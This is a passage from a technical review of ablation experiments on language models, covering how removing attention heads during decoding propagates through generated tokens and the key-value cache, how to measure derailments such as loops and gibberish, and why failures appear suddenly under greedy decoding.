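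Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Positions Are Not Facts* that cached entries can preserve a lot of information in this way. They gave three models 600 short histories in which later facts replaced earlier ones. In one history, the creator of a comic-book character works for Dark Horse Comics, and an update then names a different creator, who works for Pixar. After the model had processed the whole history, they blocked all attention to the old record and asked who employed the original creator.

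The models still answered most of these questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues then recomputed every cache entry from the old record onward, with the record hidden and all positions unchanged. Accuracy fell from 74.0% to 32.7% in Qwen3-4B, from 80.2% to 60.3% in Llama-3.2-3B, and from 82.3% to 44.8% in Qwen3-32B. Closing the gap in the cache without recomputing anything changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points, so the drop came from the recomputed contents of the entries. The later entries had evidently stored information from the record while the model could still attend to it.

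They hid text and left all the heads on, but the same reasoning applies to a head that has already moved information to later positions. After a null result, researchers could adapt their recomputation by stopping at token 100, reprocessing the text so far with the head removed, and then continuing without it. The text up to that point would be the same as in the ordinary mid-generation ablation, so any extra damage would come from losing what the head had left in the cache.

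### Comparing prefill with decode

*PDTrim* (2025) points out that a disturbance in prefill affects the representations of all the prompt's tokens at once, while a disturbance in one decode step affects only the current token and those after it. This suggests that prefill should be the more vulnerable phase. *PDTrim* removes whole blocks to make models run more efficiently, and it removes fewer in prefill because accuracy drops more there.

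Shao and colleagues found the opposite for a much narrower intervention. They did not ablate heads. They removed part of the residual stream at a single layer, whichever components had written it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - QQ^\top h$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at the current position, written as a column vector, and the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The product $QQ^\top h$ is the part of $h$ that lies along those directions. Shao and colleagues chose the directions by recording the stream during decode passes on several tasks, finding its main directions of variation, and keeping those that accounted for at least 0.1% of the retained variation on every task.

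They then removed 48 of these directions, out of 4,096 dimensions, at layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested the model on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. Removing them during decode lowered accuracy by 19.5 points on average, while removing them during prefill raised it by 0.7 points. On QASC, a set of science questions, the intact model scored 48.9%, compared with 13.7% when the directions were removed during decode and 49.0% when they were removed during prefill. Removing 48 random directions had almost no effect in either phase.

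These directions came from decode passes, which could bias the comparison towards a larger effect in decode. However, when Shao and colleagues took 48 directions from prefill and removed them in prefill, average accuracy changed by only 0.6 points. The conflict with *PDTrim* is most likely due to the size of the intervention. During prefill, the model may still work after losing a few dozen directions at one layer, but not after losing whole blocks.

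Shao and colleagues also argue, on less secure evidence, that directions estimated from prefill usually have little effect when removed in decode. Their experiment with 48 directions supported this. With 126 directions, however, accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 55.6% to 23.8% for directions taken from decode and to 20.4% for directions taken from prefill. The two kinds of directions had clearly different effects when the model had to write out solutions to GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 19.6% to 0.3% with the decode directions but only to 19.1% with the prefill directions.

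On longer GSM8K solutions, they also removed the shared directions during only the first, middle or last third of decoding. All three versions reduced accuracy, the middle third most, and removing the directions throughout reduced it to zero. The model was therefore using them during the whole derivation, not just to state the final answer. The same design could show whether a model needs a particular head to set up a problem, to calculate or to finish.

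### How a brief ablation outlasts itself

If researchers remove a head in layer 10 of a 32-layer model during pass 40 and then restore it, the removal can still affect the rest of the text in two ways.

In the token route, removing the head during pass 40 affects later passes by changing the text. The removal changes the logits at the end of pass 40. If the most probable token changes, the model writes a different token 41 and continues from it. The head is active again by then, but the wrong token stays in the context and can lead to further errors.

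In the cache route, the ablation affects later passes through the model's stored keys and values. Without the head, the residual stream at token 40 changes from layer 10 onward, so layers 11 to 32 compute different keys and values for that token. These stay in the cache for every later pass.

Under greedy decoding, an ablation changes the next token only if it changes which token has the highest logit, so a small shift in the logits often has no immediate effect on the text. The ablation can still affect later text through the cache, even if the tokens generated while the head is removed stay the same. For example, an ablated run can match the intact run for thirty tokens after the head is restored, then diverge at token 71 because that token depends on the altered cache entry for token 40.

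A head in the final layer can affect later steps only by the token route, because no later layer computes keys and values from its output, and the final layer computes its own keys and values before the head writes anything. Ablating such a head for one step on a fixed text therefore damages exactly one prediction.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, showed that the cache alone can carry the effect of an intervention. They wrote the first turn of a conversation in advance and, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct processed it, added a vector for a concept such as "death" or "truth" to layers 21 to 42. They then stopped adding the vector and asked the model whether someone had injected a concept into its activations. The words were the same with and without the injection, so only the cache could carry the difference.

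When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model might detect such an injection, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.8% without an injection to 39.9% with one. Without the document, it rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Questions with obvious factual answers shifted by less than 0.2 points. The cache contained a trace of the intervention in each case, but its effect on the output depended on what the model had to do next.

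This was steering, which adds a strong and meaningful signal across 22 layers, so a missing head may not leave an equally clear trace. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected random noise of the same size, the model's answers hardly changed. An ablation may fall anywhere between these two cases.

There is also evidence that disturbances in the cache often fade. *Accelerating Prefilling via Decoding-time Contribution Sparsity* (2025) skipped part of the attention computation for tokens 512 to 1,024 of a fixed text, then measured perplexity at tokens 1,920 to 2,048. Skipping it in half the layers raised perplexity by only 0.01 to 0.02, but skipping it in all layers still had a noticeable effect. The paper proposes that many attention scores influence predictions only briefly, for instance over the next 128 tokens.

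These findings are compatible. Most later tokens may not depend on the missing information, and the few that do would barely change the perplexity. Similarly, the factual questions in the steering experiment showed almost no effect. A low average effect on later text is good evidence that an ablation has not broken the model in general, but it does not rule out an error in a single number that a derivation needs later.

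### Bursts and scattered dropout

Struniawski tested whether removing many heads at once hurts a model's performance more than removing the same number a few at a time. The test used Qwen3-8B and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on 250 problems from GSM8K. Both models worked step by step with greedy decoding and a limit of 512 new tokens, and Qwen's separate "thinking" mode was off.

Each burst zeroed a random 40% of the heads in the upper half of the model, which has 576 heads in Qwen and 512 in LLaMA, for three consecutive tokens. In the main experiment, a new burst began about every 21 tokens on average, so the model lost $0.4 \times 3/21$, or 5.7%, of these heads' outputs overall. The control zeroed the same number of outputs but spread them across the text. In Qwen, it zeroed about 33 heads in a typical pass, compared with 230 in each pass of a burst.

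| Model | Intact | Scattered | Bursts | Solved only with scattered dropout | Solved only with bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 93.6% | 91.2% | 78.8% | 39 | 8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.2% | 84.0% | 76.8% | 36 | 18 |

In Qwen, bursts removed 8,897 head outputs per problem and scattered dropout removed 8,631. In LLaMA, the counts were 6,626 and 6,437. These totals are close enough that the difference is unlikely to explain the results.

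For Qwen, a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance ($p = 5.5 \times 10^{-6}$). For LLaMA, the evidence is weaker ($p = 0.0198$) and misses Struniawski's preregistered threshold of 0.01. When bursts were half as likely to start, LLaMA did clearly worse with bursts than with scattered dropout (81.2% against 89.2%, $p = 0.0017$), but Qwen's drop was not clear (88.0% against 92.4%, $p = 0.061$). Together, the four comparisons give reasonable support for the claim that removing the head in bursts does more harm than removing it at scattered points.

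In a follow-up on 100 of the problems, Struniawski tested whether the harm comes from losing many heads in one pass or from losing them for several passes in a row. The follow-up added a condition that removed 40% of the heads at isolated single steps. Qwen solved 94% of the problems with scattered dropout, 84% with isolated steps and 77% with bursts. The 10-point drop from scattered to isolated was just significant after correction for multiple tests ($p = 0.0425$), but the further drop to bursts was not ($p = 0.19$). LLaMA solved 84%, 82% and 82%, which differ too little to support any conclusion about the cause.

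These percentages depend heavily on chance, because each problem had only one random schedule per condition. The follow-up drew new schedules, with longer gaps between bursts and about 13% fewer removals. On the same 100 problems, Qwen scored 6 points lower under bursts than under scattered dropout with the old schedules, and 17 points lower with the new ones. LLaMA scored 5 points lower with the old schedules and 2 points lower with the new ones. Under bursts, the answers to a quarter of the problems changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

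This affects the main experiment less. If the schedules were independent across problems, averaging over 250 problems also averages over 250 schedules. But we can learn very little from a failure on any one problem, and we can't reliably determine from the follow-up how much of the damage came from intensity and how much from duration. Running each problem with many schedules would fix both weaknesses.

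Struniawski explains the failures with an "autoregressive attractor trap" hypothesis. During a burst, the model writes a wrong intermediate result or a premature conclusion, and also stores perturbed keys and values. When the heads are restored, they attend to this damaged context, and greedy decoding continues from the error without recovering. The hypothesis combines the token route and the cache route.

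Struniawski presents this as an interpretation, not a proven mechanism. The original protocol had planned an experiment to restore the cache after a burst, but the follow-up with isolated steps replaced it. The program also did not save the models' full answers, so readers cannot look up where each derivation first went wrong.

The removal counts also imply repeated bursts, about 13 in an average Qwen solution and 11 in an average LLaMA solution. A wrong answer might result from an early burst whose damage lasted, as the hypothesis requires, or from a late burst that occurred while the model was writing the final number. Even if early damage did last, a wrong number in the text could explain it without any contribution from the cache. Testing for persistence requires a single burst followed by a long stretch with every head working.

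### A design that would separate the routes

The two-by-two design proposed here varies the tokens and the cache independently. It is simplest when the ablation lasts one step. In pass $s$, the model stores an entry for token $s$ and chooses token $s+1$. Token $s$ is the same in both runs, so when the pass ends, the runs can differ only in the stored entry and token $s+1$.

1. Run the intact model to the end of pass $s$. Save its cache entry for token $s$ and its choice of token $s+1$.
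2. Repeat pass $s$ from the same starting point with the chosen heads removed, and save the same two items.
3. Combine each cache entry with each choice of token, which gives four starting points.
4. Restore all the heads, let the model continue from each starting point, and score the four answers.

| | Clean cache | Perturbed cache |
|---|---|---|
| **Intact token** | Ordinary generation | Cache route alone |
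| **Altered token** | Token route alone | Ordinary one-step ablation |

If accuracy falls whenever the token is altered, with either cache, the damage passes through the text. If accuracy falls with the perturbed cache even when the token is intact, the cache also carries damage. If accuracy falls only when both are altered, the model can recover from either change alone, perhaps because a clean cache helps it detect and correct a wrong word.

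Often the ablation will not change the chosen token, so the two rows will be identical. These cases still test the cache route, but researchers should report them separately, because including them in the average would understate the token route's effect when the token does change.

A burst of several steps takes more work, because once one token changes, the model processes different text for the rest of the burst. Researchers would get the intact tokens with a perturbed cache by feeding the intact run's text through the model and removing the heads during the burst, much as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied their vector to a fixed conversation. They would get the altered tokens with a clean cache by feeding the ablated run's text through the intact model, which resembles the recomputation by Zhou and colleagues. In the first case, the perturbed cache entries would not exactly match those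 of the real burst, because they would belong to different tokens.

Either version needs several interruption points per problem and matched controls. Heads in the final layer also provide a check on the code. Removing them for one step cannot change the cache, so the two columns of the table should match exactly.

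## How the output goes wrong, and how to measure it

An ablated model can write the wrong number, repeat a sentence until it reaches the token limit, or produce a page of broken words. All three count as failures in an accuracy score, although they probably reflect different kinds of damage. Researchers therefore need to record what went wrong as well as how often.

### What a reader sees

A derailment is a lasting departure from competent output, unlike a slip that the model corrects a few words later. The examples in the table are invented responses to an invented prompt: "A train leaves at 14:20 and the journey takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive? End with 'Answer:' and the time." The correct answer is 15:55.

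| Derailment | Constructed example |
|---|---|
| Loop | The train leaves at 14:20. The train |
| Gibberish | The 14 leave- of minute, have.and to the. arrives no 95 it |
| Drift from the topic | The train leaves at 14:20. Railways changed how people thought about time, and many towns |
| Missing answer format | 95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes, so it gets in at 15:55. |
| Early stopping | 95 minutes is 1 hour and |
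| Absent stopping | Answer: 15:55. A bus leaves at 09:10 and the journey takes 40 minutes. When does |
| Fluent but wrong | 95 minutes is 1 hour 45 minutes. Answer: 16:05 |

These categories overlap. A looping output usually runs to the token limit, so it also fails to stop, and a text that drifts may never state an answer. It is better to give an output every label that fits than to pick one, and to note where each problem begins. Fluent but wrong text is the easiest failure to miss. It can appear when researchers mask retrieval heads, which copy information from a long context into the output.

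These labels describe the text but don't identify its cause. Loops are common even in intact models. Dong, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *On-the-Fly Attention Modulation for Neural Generation*, had a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large continue short stories by five sentences under greedy decoding. In 35.4% of cases, a sentence exactly repeated the one before it. Rebalancing the attention weights towards earlier sentences reduced this to 17.5% without removing any heads. A count of loops after an ablation is therefore hard to interpret without the intact model's count on the same prompts.

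### The first differing token

The most sensitive measure is the point at which the ablated model first departs from the intact one. Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues (2023), in *Divergent Token Metrics*, define it for compressed models, but it applies equally to ablated ones. Let $y$ be the text that the intact model writes under greedy decoding after prompt $X$, and let $p'$ be the ablated model's probabilities. The number of tokens that match before the first difference is

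$$\text{FDT} = \min\Big\{t : \arg\max_v\, p'(v \mid X, y_{<t}) \neq y_t\Big\} - 1$$

Computing it takes one teacher-forced pass through the intact model's text, because the ablated model would have written the same tokens up to the first mismatch. To match a decode-only ablation, the hook must not modify the prompt's positions during that pass.

Deiseroth and colleagues tested the measure on Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They set either the smallest weights or randomly chosen ones to zero. The first differing token distinguished the two treatments, while perplexity did no better than guessing.

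However, the first differing token may be a harmless synonym. Suppose the intact model has just written "95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes" and gives "So" a probability of 0.41 and "Therefore" 0.40. An ablation that shifts 0.01 or 0.02 of probability from "So" to "Therefore" changes the output, but both texts may still give the train's arrival time as 15:55. The measure would have the same value if the ablation had changed a crucial digit at that position.

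Recording the gap between the intact model's top two tokens at the point of difference makes the result easier to interpret, because a change of choice means less if the two were nearly tied. It also helps to record whether both continuations reach the same answer.

Researchers can also count every mismatch along the intact text. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) did this for a quantized model, which stores its weights with fewer bits. That model's preferred token differed from the original's at 124 of 6,531 positions, or about one in 53. If such mismatches were independent, only about 2% of 200-token answers would be unchanged in free-running generation, so even a small disturbance will change the wording of most long answers.

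The wording can also change without any intervention. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) ran models with different inference backends, the software that carries out the computation, and recorded where the outputs first differed. They differed much earlier on hard benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of science questions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces such differences to rounding, which makes a sum depend slightly on the order in which the computer adds the numbers. With greedy decoding in a common low-precision format, changing the batch size or the type or number of GPUs shifted a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9% and its response length by up to 9,000 tokens.

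Ablation studies need a noise baseline, which is a second run of the intact model under whatever conditions vary between the experimental runs. Keeping the hardware, software and batch size fixed removes much of the noise. Researchers who use a company's hosted model have less control over these conditions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that such services can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting for greedy decoding.

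### The log-probability of a fixed text

The log-probability of a fixed text, and the perplexity computed from it, change smoothly with the model's predictions, so they can reveal damage too small to change which tokens the model picks. But they depend only on the probabilities of the tokens in that text, so they don't show which other token the model might rank higher.

For example, suppose the intact model gives the correct token a probability of 0.45 and its closest rival 0.44. After an ablation, the correct token still has 0.45, but the rival has 0.46. The perplexity of the text hasn't changed, but greedy decoding now picks the wrong token. Deiseroth and colleagues prove more generally that two sets of predictions can have almost equal perplexity on a text and still disagree at every step of greedy decoding.

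They recommend scoring the intact model's own greedy output instead of a human text. In that case, perplexity does limit the number of mismatches. Wherever the ablated model prefers a different token, the original token's probability is at most one half, because another token has at least as much. Each mismatch therefore adds at least $\log 2$ to the total negative log-probability. If $N$ is the number of generated tokens and $\text{PPL}'$ is the ablated model's perplexity on them, then

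$$\text{mismatches} \le \frac{N \log \text{PPL}'}{\log 2}$$

With 100 tokens and a perplexity of 1.1, there can be at most 13 mismatches. But a high perplexity does not mean there must be mismatches, because the ablated model may have become less certain while still ranking the same tokens first.

### Repetition and entropy

A simple repetition rate is the share of $n$-grams, or sequences of $n$ tokens, that have already occurred in the output:

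$$\text{rep}_n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

If each word is one token, "the train leaves the train leaves the train leaves" contains eight pairs of adjacent words but only three distinct pairs, so $\text{rep}_2 = 1 - 3/8 = 0.625$.

What counts as repetition depends on $n$ and on how much text is examined at a time. A measure that counts repeated single words within a 20-token window will flag an ordinary paragraph that uses "the" often, but will miss a 60-token paragraph that the model writes over and over. Measures based on long sequences avoid the first problem, but may miss a text that keeps returning to the same few words in different orders. None of these measures distinguishes a loop from a chorus or a table of similar entries, and all of them score a one-word answer as free of repetition.

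Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of $\log 4$, or about 1.39. If one of them has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.17. Entropy is often very low when a model has settled into a loop, since the next token is easy to predict, and may be high when the model produces gibberish.

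Neither connection is reliable. Greedy decoding picks the top token however small its lead, so a model could repeat a word that has a probability of only 0.10 while the remaining probability is spread over thousands of alternatives. A model can also be just as certain of a wrong digit as of the right one. Entropy measured during free-running generation is also hard to compare, because the two models are then predicting different texts. Measuring both models on the same text shows how the ablation itself changes the entropy.

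### Answer format and completed answers

In tasks with a checkable answer, the answer-format rate is the share of outputs from which a program can extract an answer. It is an easy way to detect loops and early stopping, but a model that writes "Answer: 12" to every question would score 100%. A strict program would also reject correct answers in an unexpected format, such as the constructed output that says "it gets in at 15:55".

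Researchers sometimes report accuracy among completed answers, to separate wrong reasoning from a failure to finish. If unfinished answers count as wrong, the two measures are linked:

$$\text{overall accuracy} = \text{completion rate} \times \text{accuracy among completed answers}$$

Suppose an intact model completes all of 100 problems and gets 90 right. After an ablation, it completes 40 and gets 36 right. Overall accuracy has fallen from 90% to 36%, but accuracy among completed answers is still 90%. The model may nevertheless reason worse on the problems it completes, because those 40 may be the easiest ones. If the intact model solved all 40, accuracy on them has dropped from 100% to 90%. Comparing the two models only on problems that both completed corrects part of this bias, but it leaves out the problems on which the damage was worst.

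The completion rate depends on the token limit. An ablated model that writes longer but sound solutions will seem to fail under a tight limit, so it's worth rerunning some of the unfinished answers with a higher limit.

### A symptom checklist for damaged models

None of these measures can detect vague or confused writing. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) used a method from the study of aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage. They damaged five models of about 1 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families and scored 112,426 outputs against a checklist of symptoms.

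They damaged weight matrices, not single heads. In each test they chose one of seven matrices in a layer: the query, key, value or output matrix of the attention block, or the gate, up or down matrix of the feed-forward network. They then set a random share of its entries to zero:

$$\tilde{W} = W \odot M, \qquad M_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(1 - s)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and each entry of the mask $M$ is 1 with probability $1-s$ and 0 otherwise. The severity $s$ is therefore the expected share of weights removed. It took the values 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, plus 0 for the intact model.

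A partial mask damages every head in a layer to some extent. At full severity, removing the value or output matrix leaves every head in the layer with no output, and removing the query or key matrix makes every head attend uniformly. The Gemma model has 8 heads per layer, OLMo has 16 and Llama has 32.

The models answered 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, a test that includes describing a scene, repeating a sentence, and answering questions such as "Do you cut grass with an axe?" They used greedy decoding and wrote at most 80 tokens per answer. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then marked each of 21 symptoms as present or absent. The symptoms fall into five categories: meaning, grammar, fluency, word form, and a last group that covers repetition, stock phrases and departures from the topic.

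The outputs included most of the derailments in the table above. After Roll and colleagues removed the key matrix in layer 12, a model repeated "The boy is pushing the girl" until the excerpt ended. Removing the value matrix in layer 0 produced strings of disconnected words. One model began by describing a park and ended by refusing the request.

### What the symptoms show

Damage to the attention block caused symptoms about as often as damage to the feed-forward network (56.8% and 59.4% of outputs), but the mix of symptoms differed slightly. Roll and colleagues treated the 21 symptom rates as a vector and measured the distance between the average vectors for the two kinds of damage, comparing only lesions of the same severity in the same layer of the same model. The distance was 3.73 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 5.66), about as large as the effect of raising the severity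 by one step. At full severity, it was 8.05 points.

These are differences between averages, so you can infer little from them about any single lesion. When a classifier used the symptoms to predict which kind of component was damaged in a model outside its training data, its balanced accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The details are also less settled than the overall difference. Feed-forward damage made unclear meaning 2.72 points more common, and this result held up after correction for testing many symptoms. Roll and colleagues associate attention damage with problems of fluency and word form, but in the same matched comparison, false starts, a fluency symptom, were about 1 point more common after feed-forward damage.

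They also found that query and key lesions had similar effects, as did value and output lesions, and connected this to the roles of these matrices in attention. But at full severity the two lesions in each pair are equivalent by construction, so only the partial lesions can provide independent evidence for the grouping.

Symptoms of meaning and grammar were most common after damage to early layers, while those of fluency and word form peaked after damage about 60% of the way through the model. Damage beyond about 70% caused almost no symptoms. Roll and colleagues rescaled each symptom to its own maximum, so their map shows where each symptom peaks but not how common it is. On average, a given word-form symptom appeared in only about one output in 500, so the location of its peak is uncertain.

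### Problems with the checklist

The intact models already showed many of the same symptoms. On open-ended prompts, the rates of symptoms in the category covering repetition, stock phrases and departures from the topic averaged 32.3% without damage and 33.4% with it. Greedy decoding contributes to this. In the Gemma model, moderate random sampling and a penalty on repeated tokens eliminated the loops caused by gate lesions. The same change made the symptom profile of key lesions almost unrelated to their profile under greedy decoding (a cosine similarity of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same profile).

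The scorer is another source of doubt. When a second model, Gemma 4, rated 300 of the outputs, its marks matched the scorer's 93.6% of the time. But most symptoms are usually absent, so two raters' marks can often match by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.455, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With a Qwen model as the second rater, on 500 outputs, it was 0.026. Roll and colleagues therefore rely on the overall profile rather than on individual symptoms. They also found a difference between attention and feed-forward damage in simple text statistics, which don't require a scorer.

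A symptom checklist can miss even a complete collapse. In one control experiment, Roll and colleagues removed the key matrices from layers 0 to 12 of the Gemma model all at once. The average response shrank to about a tenth of its usual length, from 27.4 to 2.9. Yet Gemma 4, checking for ten of the symptoms, marked at least one in 20% of the responses, the same rate as for the intact model. The rubric was designed for people who are trying to speak, and it works poorly on very short output, which a simple length count would have caught.

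The log-probability of human text also rose after damage, when it would be expected to fall. Roll and colleagues scored 50 transcripts of speakers without aphasia. The mean log-probability per token rose from −11.27 in the intact Gemma model to −10.58 after removal of the layer 10 key matrix, and to −8.54 after removal of the gate matrix, so by this measure both lesions improved the model. The proposed explanation is that the damaged model concentrates its probability on very common words, which occur often in speech. Measuring entropy on the same transcripts would help to test that. The transcripts were extremely unlikely even under the intact model, so the same rise may not occur with text that the model normally predicts well.

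The effects were also harder to find in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where damage to a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. Symptoms did appear when Roll and colleagues damaged several layers at once. Removing 25% of the gate weights caused loops in 41% of outputs, compared with 2% for the key weights. This was a small follow-up, not a repeat of the full study. But if damage to a whole matrix in one layer has no visible effect on short prompts, the same checklist is unlikely to detect the loss of one head in a model of that size.

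### Do induction heads cause repetition or prevent it?

Induction heads continue patterns that have already occurred, so removing them should make a model repeat itself less. Two studies tested this and got opposite results.

In an independent project on GPT-2 small, a researcher removed the six strongest induction heads and measured local repetition. This score counts repeated tokens within short windows and averages over windows of different sizes. It rose by 0.3065 when the induction heads were removed and fell by 0.0170 when other heads, chosen at random, were removed instead. The researcher first noticed the effect with the prompt "The capital of India is". The intact model's top prediction for the next word was "home", while the ablated model's was "India", a word already in the prompt.

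In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) started with 100 texts in which the intact model had fallen into repetition under greedy decoding. They zeroed the heads' attention weights from the point where the repetition began. Zeroing the top 3% of induction heads sharply reduced the number of repetitive outputs, but zeroing more brought the repetition back. Zeroing random heads also reduced repetition somewhat.

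| | GPT-2 project | Doan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small, 144 heads | LLaMA-3.1-8B, 1,024 heads |
| Starting state | Ordinary prompts | Texts that had begun to repeat |
| Heads removed | 6 (4.2%) in the main comparison | 31 (3%) at the sharp drop |
| Measure | Repeated tokens in short windows | Number of outputs with repetitive phrases |
| Effect of removing induction heads | More repetition | Less repetition, then a rebound |
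| Effect of removing other heads | Almost none | Some reduction |

The share of heads removed does not explain the conflict. In GPT-2 small, repetition peaked when the researcher removed four heads (2.8%) and declined after that. In LLaMA, repetition dropped sharply at 31 heads (3%). However, removing four heads and removing 31 may not be comparable in other ways.

The difference in measures could explain part of this. Doan and colleagues counted a text as repetitive if a sequence of ten tokens repeated three times at regular intervals within 100 tokens. A GPT-2 output that uses "India" twice in one sentence would raise the local repetition score but fall far short of this definition. Some of the increase in GPT-2 may therefore be ordinary word reuse rather than looping.

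The most important difference seems to be how repetitive the texts were before ablation. Every text in the LLaMA experiment was already repetitive, so an ablation could only lower the count, while most texts in the GPT-2 project presumably had room to become more repetitive. Any disturbance that changes one token might break a loop, which would explain why ablating random heads also reduced repetition in the LLaMA experiment. Only the reduction beyond that of random heads is specific to induction heads.

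A plausible explanation is that the effect of induction heads depends on what the context contains. In a varied context, they help the model use specific information from earlier in the text. Without them, a small model may fall back on common words and words it has just seen. Once the context contains a repeated phrase, the same heads promote the next word of that phrase, so removing them makes the model less likely to keep repeating it.

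The rebound in LLaMA also fits this account if heavy damage pushes the model back towards a few common words. There is some evidence of heavy damage at these doses. When Doan and colleagues asked the same model to recognise letter patterns from ten examples, removing 3% of induction heads lowered recall of the patterned sequences by about 77 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for random heads. They also saw broken outputs. In their discussion, they attribute the collapse to removing three or more heads, but their detailed results show it at 3%, or 31 heads, with hardly any loss at 1%. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), whose design they followed, reports a smaller drop in Llama-3-8B, from 67.3 to 51.3. Removing random heads raised the score slightly, to 68.5. A fall in repetition at this dose therefore doesn't mean that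 the text has improved, because gibberish also contains few repeated phrases.

The way the heads were selected could also explain the GPT-2 result. GPT-2 small contains at least one head, head 7 in layer 10, that lowers the probability of a token when earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. On a repeated random sequence, such a head can attend to the same position as an induction head, so a search based only on attention could select it. Removing it would increase repetition. Checking whether each selected head raises or lowers the logit of the attended token would show whether the search selected such a head.

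The direct way to resolve the conflict is to test both starting states in the same model. Researchers would remove the same induction heads while the model continues ordinary prompts and texts that have begun to loop, use several doses, and score all the outputs with both measures. As a control, they would also remove random heads matched by layer and number. If the account based on context is right, the effect should change sign between the two starting states. If GPT-2 becomes more repetitive in both, the model or the choice of heads is a better explanation.

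### Why restoring the heads adds little

In the GPT-2 project, the researcher also used activation patching, putting activations from the intact model back into the model without induction heads. This reversed 96.5% of the increase in repetition, and the researcher concluded that removing the induction heads had caused the increase.

The trouble is that putting back exactly what an ablation removed recreates the intact model. Write $R$ for the repetition score. A recovery rate usually has the form

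$$\text{recovery} = \frac{R_{\text{ablated}} - R_{\text{restored}}}{R_{\text{ablated}} - R_{\text{intact}}}$$

If the restored model is the same as the intact one, $R_{\text{restored}}$ equals $R_{\text{intact}}$ and the recovery is 100% by construction. This holds for any set of heads whose removal changes the score. A result close to 100% is a check that the code removes and restores the right activations, but it adds almost nothing to the ablation result. The comparison with random heads is much better evidence that induction heads are special in this respect.

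Restoring only part of the ablated heads' output would be more informative. Researchers could restore one head at a time to see which of the six matters, or send the restored output to only one later component. Resample ablation of the same heads would also help show whether the model depends on their information about the current text or only on their typical output.

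## Why failures come suddenly

The damage from an ablation often grows much faster than the size of the ablation. When Doan and colleagues removed 1% of LLaMA's induction heads, the model recognised letter patterns almost as well as before, but when they removed 3%, its recall fell by about 77 points. The model may have lost a whole mechanism, if the remaining heads could compensate for the missing ones only until too few were left. But greedy decoding can also turn a gradual change in scores into an abrupt change of token, and a tiny error rate per step can ruin most long texts. Researchers need to rule out both effects before they draw conclusions about the heads.

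### A small shift can change the token

Suppose the intact model's preferred token leads its closest rival by 0.5 in logits, and no other token is plausible. One ablation narrows the lead by 0.4 and another by 0.6:

| Shift | Lead | Probability of the original token | Greedy decoding writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 62.2% | the original token |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 52.5% | the original token |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 47.5% | the rival |

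The first ablation lowers the original token's probability by almost 10 points and leaves the text unchanged, while the second lowers it by only 5 more points and completely changes the text from that word on. Under random sampling the change would be gradual, with the original token appearing in about 62% of runs before ablation, 52% after the first and 48% after the second. Sampling many continuations from the same point is therefore a simple way to check whether a sudden failure comes from greedy decoding.

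An ablation changes the top-ranked token only if it raises another token's logit, relative to the top token's, by more than the gap between them. Lowering every logit by 3 leaves the ranking unchanged, but raising one other logit by 0.6 is enough to change the top token if the gap was less than 0.6.

The best measurements of this effect come from experiments with rounding errors, which disturb a model far less than an ablation does. In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and Kumar R (2026) had Qwen3-0.6B write 128 tokens for each of 150 prompts. They repeated this with changes that are mathematically equivalent but round differently, such as padding the prompt or processing four prompts together. Between 60% and 69% of the texts changed. At all 296 positions where a text first differed, the intact lead was 0.375 or less, though only 10.9% of all positions had a lead that small.

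*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared two 16-bit number formats on 100 mathematics problems with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The outputs differed on 59 problems. The median lead was about 0.00001 where the outputs differed and 5.9 at comparable steps where they agreed. The rounding error accumulated over the model's 22 layers did not distinguish the steps that changed from those that did not.

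An ablation can overturn much larger leads than rounding error can, and it pushes the logits in a systematic direction. Still, a mild ablation should first change the text where the intact model was nearly undecided. The first word that differs may therefore reflect the intact model's uncertainty more than the missing head's function. Running both models in 32-bit precision helps to reduce the effect of rounding on the comparison. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, over 90% of a reasoning model's answers varied between hardware configurations in a 16-bit format, but only 2.2% did in 32-bit.

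A changed token is often harmless. When Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct write short programs in both formats, only 26.2% of the programs matched token for token, but 97.6% had the same test result. The effect was larger in mathematics, where changing the format altered whether the final answer was correct on 19% of the problems.

### Small error rates add up

If a text consists of $T$ steps and each fails with probability $e$, the share of runs without any error is

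$$P(\text{no error}) = (1 - e)^T$$

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, about 82% of 200-step runs finish without an error, but at 1% only about 13% do. A test of single steps would show accuracy falling from 99.9% to 99%, which is easy to dismiss.

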